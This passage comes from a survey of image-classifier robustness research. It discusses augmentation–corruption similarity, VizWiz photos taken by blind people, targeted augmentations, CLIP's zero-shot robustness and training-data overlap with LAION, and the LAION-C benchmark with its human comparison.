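Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed a broader explanation, which is that an augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble it. To measure resemblance, they describe each edit t by how much it changes a standard network's internal features h, averaged over many pictures x:

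f(t) = average of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest edit a that the method produces:

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

They use the closest edit because a few good examples seem to be enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

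Mintun and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Some resemblances are easy to miss, such as the one between motion blur and several overlaid copies of a picture, each shifted sideways. AugMix overlays shifted copies in this way, and it lowered ResNet-50's corruption error for motion blur from 84 to 66 although it contains no blur operation. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training therefore doesn't make them unfamiliar to the network.

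To test corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new ones, including sparkles and checkerboards, and kept the ten least similar. They set the severities so that a standard network did about as well on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on the original.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error reduction on ImageNet-C | Error reduction on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
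| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new set, training with noise patches lost nearly all its benefit, while the broader methods kept more than half of theirs. Models that owed their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data showed no consistent drop, so the new set isn't simply harder. These are averages, and the benefit varied widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on one wave-like noise from 79% to 48%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 77% to 74%.

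Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance could also settle the dispute between Hendrycks and Taori, since the two teams used different real shifts. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because ImageNet-C-bar is synthetic.

### Photographs by blind people

A harder test uses photos that blind people took with their phones and sent to remote helpers to find out what they showed. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, which contains 8,900 of these photos and covers 200 ImageNet classes. A photo can have several labels, and a model gets credit for naming any of them. Most of the photos also have notes on their flaws. Bad framing is the most common, followed by blur and rotation.

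The average model was 10.3 points less accurate on flawed pictures than on clean ones. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari also plotted 90 models' accuracy on ImageNet-C against their accuracy on the flawed pictures. The slope was 0.56 overall and 0.42 for blur alone, so models that scored ten points higher on synthetic blur tended to score about four points higher on real blur. These slopes may overstate how much gains on synthetic corruption carry over to real flaws, because better classifiers do better on both tests.

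Comparing versions of the same network removes much of that problem. These scores are from Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari's full results.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C accuracy | VizWiz, clean | VizWiz, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.6% | 47.7% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50 with a smoothing filter | 76.8% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
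| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 56.7% | 44.5% | 34.1% |
| EfficientNet-B5 with AutoAugment | 83.6% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| The same, with AdvProp | 84.3% | 61.8% | 51.7% | 44.0% |

DeepAugment with AugMix added 17 points on ImageNet-C but lost three on the flawed pictures. It lost about as much on the clean ones, so it did not make the model more robust to the flaws. The plain ResNets may be an unusually strong baseline here, since ResNet-152 beat some EfficientNets that are far more accurate on ImageNet. But DeepAugment with AugMix also did no better here than the ResNet-50 with a smoothing filter, which scored 15 points lower on ImageNet-C.

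Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that robustness interventions have become over-optimized for synthetic corruptions. That seems right for DeepAugment, but their conclusion that interventions provide no robustness on VizWiz is too broad. AdvProp trains on both adversarial examples and ordinary images, with separate normalization statistics for each. At all eight EfficientNet sizes tested with and without AdvProp, it raised overall VizWiz accuracy by 2.7 to 5.6 points, while ImageNet accuracy changed by less than one point. Averaging over all 60 "robust" models obscures this gain because most of them use other methods.

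The results also seem to conflict with those on Real Blurry Images, where DeepAugment and AugMix helped. The images in the two test sets have different flaws: VizWiz includes badly framed photographs, which may cut off the part of the object that matters. Scores for these two methods on VizWiz's blurred pictures alone would help settle whether the results really conflict.

### Augmentations for a known shift

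All these methods try to prepare a network for unspecified shifts. Someone who knows what will change can do much better. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) observe that some differences between domains are useful for classification. The exact trees behind an animal don't generally help identify its species, but the habitat does. For example, wild elephants don't live in Guatemala. An augmentation should therefore randomize the trees while preserving the habitat.

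The augmentation for iWildCam cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another training camera that has also recorded that species. The one for Camelyon17 randomly varies the colours of the two dyes used to stain the tissue, without changing the shape of the cells.

| | Previous best | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 75.3% | 90.5% |

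The Camelyon17 gain is far larger than the variation between random seeds, which is high on that dataset. The method also gave effective robustness on iWildCam. Wiles and colleagues had found that general colour changes hurt performance on Camelyon17, so restricting the changes to stain colours seems to matter.

Gao and colleagues explain the gains with a linear model, in which they prove that targeted augmentation lowers the expected error on new domains. Suppose only one training camera stands in a savanna, and its background contains two trees. The network can then use the trees to predict savanna animals, and more pictures from that camera wouldn't correct this. With enough cameras, the trees would no longer predict the animals, but the number of cameras needed grows with the number of background details that can vary. Pasting animals onto other backgrounds removes these details as clues,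 so fewer cameras are enough. Flipping the pictures wouldn't help, because the trees remain, and using random backgrounds would also remove the habitat, which is a useful clue.

The method depends on knowing which features to scramble, and in both cases that took expertise. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) extends targeted augmentation to an image's frequencies as well as its pixels.

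### Conditions for transfer

Training on edited images has helped most clearly when the edits change the same thing as the real shift and preserve the evidence for the class. Stain colour is the best example. Renditions also fit this pattern, since DeepAugment and repainting both disturb texture. If nobody knows the shift in advance, a broad mixture of edits is more likely to include something relevant than noise alone.

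Even a good match doesn't guarantee a gain of the same size. The gain on real blur was about a third of the gain on synthetic blur, and the method by Yang, Shi and colleagues also helped much less in real bad weather than on digitally corrupted street scenes. The match is also hard to check beforehand. The distance that Mintun and colleagues use requires the same picture with and without the corruption, and a blurry photograph from Flickr has no sharp version. AdvProp's gains on VizWiz are harder to explain by a match, because AdvProp trains on adversarial examples, which phone cameras don't produce.

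Training against synthetic corruption has mostly failed to help when the objects or scenes differ, as with the French storefronts, and on ImageNetV2, where the exact change is unknown.

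## Whether the benchmarks still test anything new for web-trained models

Training on edited images gives a moderate gain on some natural shifts. Training on images from the web gives a much larger gain, but those images may include the same kinds as the test sets. A test set is a shift only relative to particular training data. Drawings are a shift for ImageNet models because ImageNet's makers tried to exclude them, but they may not be a shift for models trained on images from the web, which includes drawings.

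*The Many Faces of Robustness* raised this problem early. A large ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet misclassified 57.5% of ImageNet-R. The best data augmentation reduced the error to 47.9%, while pretraining on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, reduced it to 24.2%. But Instagram has many paintings and cartoons, which ImageNet-R also contains. The team wrote that they could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network without examining the training images.

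### CLIP's zero-shot scores

The question became more pressing in 2021, when OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers u, and the other turns a piece of text into a list v of the same length. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, describes the training task as finding a picture's real caption among 32,768 pieces of text. The loss for picture i is

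loss = −ln [ exp(sim(uᵢ, vᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(sim(uᵢ, vⱼ)/T) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and T is a number that training adjusts. The loss is small when the real caption is much more similar to the picture than the other texts are. A second loss compares each text with the pictures in the same way.

For zero-shot classification, a trained CLIP chooses the class sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", that is most similar to the picture.

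*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

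No earlier robustness method had come close to this. The ImageNet-A gap is partly due to the dataset's filter, which selected pictures that ResNets get wrong, but the filter doesn't explain the gaps in the other rows.

Radford and colleagues already suspected that CLIP's training data explained some of its advantage, and they attributed the large gain on ImageNet-R to the amount of creative content in that data. They also searched the data for near-copies of test pictures from 35 datasets and found that the copies seldom changed accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But a search for copies can't detect training images that only share a style with the test pictures, such as other cartoons drawn in the same way.

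CLIP correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 99.75% for people. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing like these digits in its training data. They called it a "naive assumption" that a large and varied training set would make all data effectively in-distribution.

CLIP's advantage is also mostly limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models on its tests other than natural shifts. Feuer and colleagues likewise found that CLIP keeps far more of its accuracy on natural shifts than on artificial ones.

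### Removing the most similar training images

OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, but researchers can run similar experiments with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first checked how closely the collection resembles the test sets. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

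They then removed the similar images and trained CLIP again from scratch:

1. Start with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates within the collection, and add ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test picture, find the most similar ImageNet training image, using the cosine similarity of CLIP's picture features.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test picture than that.

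Suppose the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Every web image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 is removed from the training set, including near-copies and most other lighthouse sketches. Repeating this for every test image leaves a training set that is no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

| Test set | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
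|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |

An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage there was therefore about 36 points, and removing the most similar images reduced it by five points, or roughly 15%. On the last three test sets, removing those images changed almost nothing.

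This rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but it leaves many drawings in the training set. If the test picture is a sketch of a dog, the method deletes similar dog sketches and may keep sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that CLIP could combine what it learned from cat sketches with what it learned from dog photographs. They did not try to remove all drawings, partly because it was unclear whether some images, such as a photograph of a tattooed arm, should count as drawings.

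### Removing all renditions

A year later, some of the same researchers (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels and kept only the images that the classifiers were very sure about, so that about 98% of each selection would be correct.

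At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images are renditions, such as drawings, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. Even the most heavily pruned training set in the 2023 study contained at least 6.4% renditions, so the study's CLIP models were still trained on millions of them.

The team used the classifiers to build two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets, then trained CLIP from scratch on several collections of 57 million images each. The accuracies below are averages over the cleaned test sets, five with natural pictures and seven with renditions.

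| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million drawn at random from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. The number of training images and the network stayed the same, so neither explains the gain. Accuracy on renditions rose by 23 points, or by 18.5 points on the original test sets, which contain some misplaced images.

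When trained without renditions, CLIP kept only about 40% of its usual accuracy on most rendition tests. That share was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger training sets. This is plausible, but CLIP's original training set was seven times as large as their largest, and they trained only a fairly small version of the network.

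The model did learn something about renditions from natural photographs, so their abstract goes too far in saying that web-scale training creates "merely" an illusion of OOD generalization. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. More importantly, the model trained on LAION-Natural was, for its ImageNet accuracy, as robust on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on the full mixture. Drawings in the training data therefore explain most of CLIP's advantage on drawings, but not its advantage on unusual photographs.

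Web data may also contain many unusual photographs, which could explain the rest. This is much harder to check because someone would first have to define the kind of picture in ImageNet-A well enough to train a classifier to find it.

### LAION-C

The same concern applies to ImageNet-C, since the web is full of blurry and badly compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, offer three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to web-trained models. First, they searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar images. Second, modern models do well on ImageNet-C. Third, they measured how far each benchmark is from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means μ and covariances C of a network's features on two sets of images:

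FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is 0 if the means and covariances are identical. In the paper that introduced LAION-C, the FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

This shows that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is, but not that ImageNet-C falls within the distribution of web data. Part of each distance presumably comes from the objects in the pictures rather than the corruptions. Searching LAION for corruptions by name shows that it contains blurry images, but not how common they are. If web data had made these corruptions familiar, CLIP would probably have handled them unusually well, but it didn't.

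To build LAION-C, the team applied six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, for a total of 131,040 pictures.

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar colour | 4×4 to 28×28 tiles |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short, slanted strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
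| Glitched | shifts parts of the picture sideways and misaligns the colours | 4 to 20 parts |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | slight to extreme |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small squares from other photographs | 100 to 1,200 squares |

The test has only 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people can take it too. Guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Li and colleagues set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

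They tested 58 vision models. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five strengths, along with scores for humans and for two general-purpose multimodal models from 2024.

| | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Checker-board | Shapes | Stickers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02 | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
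| ViT-H, trained on LAION | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 57.3% |
| BEiT-v2 | 52.4% | 44.8% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 11.8% | 43.8% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 50.2% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
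| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

More web data doesn't guarantee a higher score. EVA-G, which was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of about 30 million images, beat a ViT-H pretrained on two billion captioned images, although EVA-G also uses higher-resolution images. Learning to fill in hidden parts can be at most part of the reason EVA-G does well on shapes and stickers, because BEiT-v2 had similar pretraining and does well only on stickers.

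The new benchmark, LAION-C, ranks models in roughly the same order as ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of models come in the same order on both. LAION-C mostly adds larger differences between the scores of good models, which are close together on ImageNet-C.

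### Is LAION-C solvable?

A low score isn't evidence of a weak model if the distortion has made the object unrecognizable. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the mildest strength and 92% at the strongest. To test whether the distorted objects could still be recognized, Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed above 99%. On the strongest vertical lines, its accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. Stickers remained the hardest distortion, at 67%.

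The pictures still contain a lot of information about the class, but that information doesn't have to come from the object. A patch of water between two stickers is decent evidence for "fish" or "boat". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network probably uses features that people wouldn't.

### Nineteen people in a dark cabin

For the human scores, the team recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. Each student sat in a dark cabin, saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions first to avoid getting used to the ones in the test. They could earn a small bonus for high accuracy. The remaining 19 students completed 11,400 trials.

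The best model beat the best person by 35 points on the checkerboard, 41 on shapes and 18 on stickers. The other three distortions were roughly ties, with the best person ahead by four points on mosaics and half a point on glitched pictures, and the best model ahead by three points on vertical lines. Each student saw 300 pictures per distortion, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points.

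The human score of 55.2% is also an average of the highest student score on each of the six distortions. Each student saw only two distortions, so no single person scored 55.2% on all six. EVA-G's lead over any one person is therefore, if anything, larger than 12 points.

In the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The students in this comparison had longer, which makes it more convincing. But the specialist vision models had an advantage over the students because they had trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, which is also the source of the test pictures. They had therefore learned which backgrounds usually go with which objects. Li and colleagues think the models used the visible background when stickers hid nearly everything else. The models' mistakes also remained quite different from people's, with an error consistency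 of at most about 0.4.

The result is good evidence that the best models can handle image damage they have probably never seen. It is weaker evidence that they recognize the objects better than people do, because the backgrounds are as informative in the test as in training.

### The price of novelty

LAION-C is new to web-trained models because hardly anyone posts images like these, so a deployed classifier will seldom encounter them either. Li and colleagues accept this and present the benchmark as a stand-in for unexpected input in general. Their experiments don't test whether a model with a higher LAION-C score does better on images from a new hospital or camera. Robustness to ordinary blur and noise predicts little about accuracy on ObjectNet, and it would be surprising if robustness to LAION-C's distortions were a much better predictor.

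Removing renditions from the training data avoids this problem. The test pictures stay realistic, and the researchers know that the model hasn't seen many like them. But researchers have to train every model from scratch, so the method can't assess a finished commercial model whose training data are secret. The models in that study were also much less accurate than current ones.

CLIP has trouble with handwritten digits, so even ordinary images can be unfamiliar to a web-trained model. Of the older sets, ObjectNet seems the most useful for testing unfamiliar images, because workers took its photographs specifically for the test. Removing the LAION images closest to ObjectNet's made almost no difference, and removing renditions did not reduce CLIP's robustness on it.

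### The ImageNet variants in 2026

Researchers still use the older test sets, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, although the best models leave little room for improvement on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. These sets can still be used to measure how adapting a web-trained model to a narrower dataset affects its performance on other images. Training a final layer on ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost ten points, but OpenAI found no average improvement across seven other test sets. CLIP may have been trained on many drawings, but they are still unlike the photographs used to adapt it. Researchers can compare its ImageNet-R scores from before and after the adaptation to see whether it has lost some of its ability to recognize such images.
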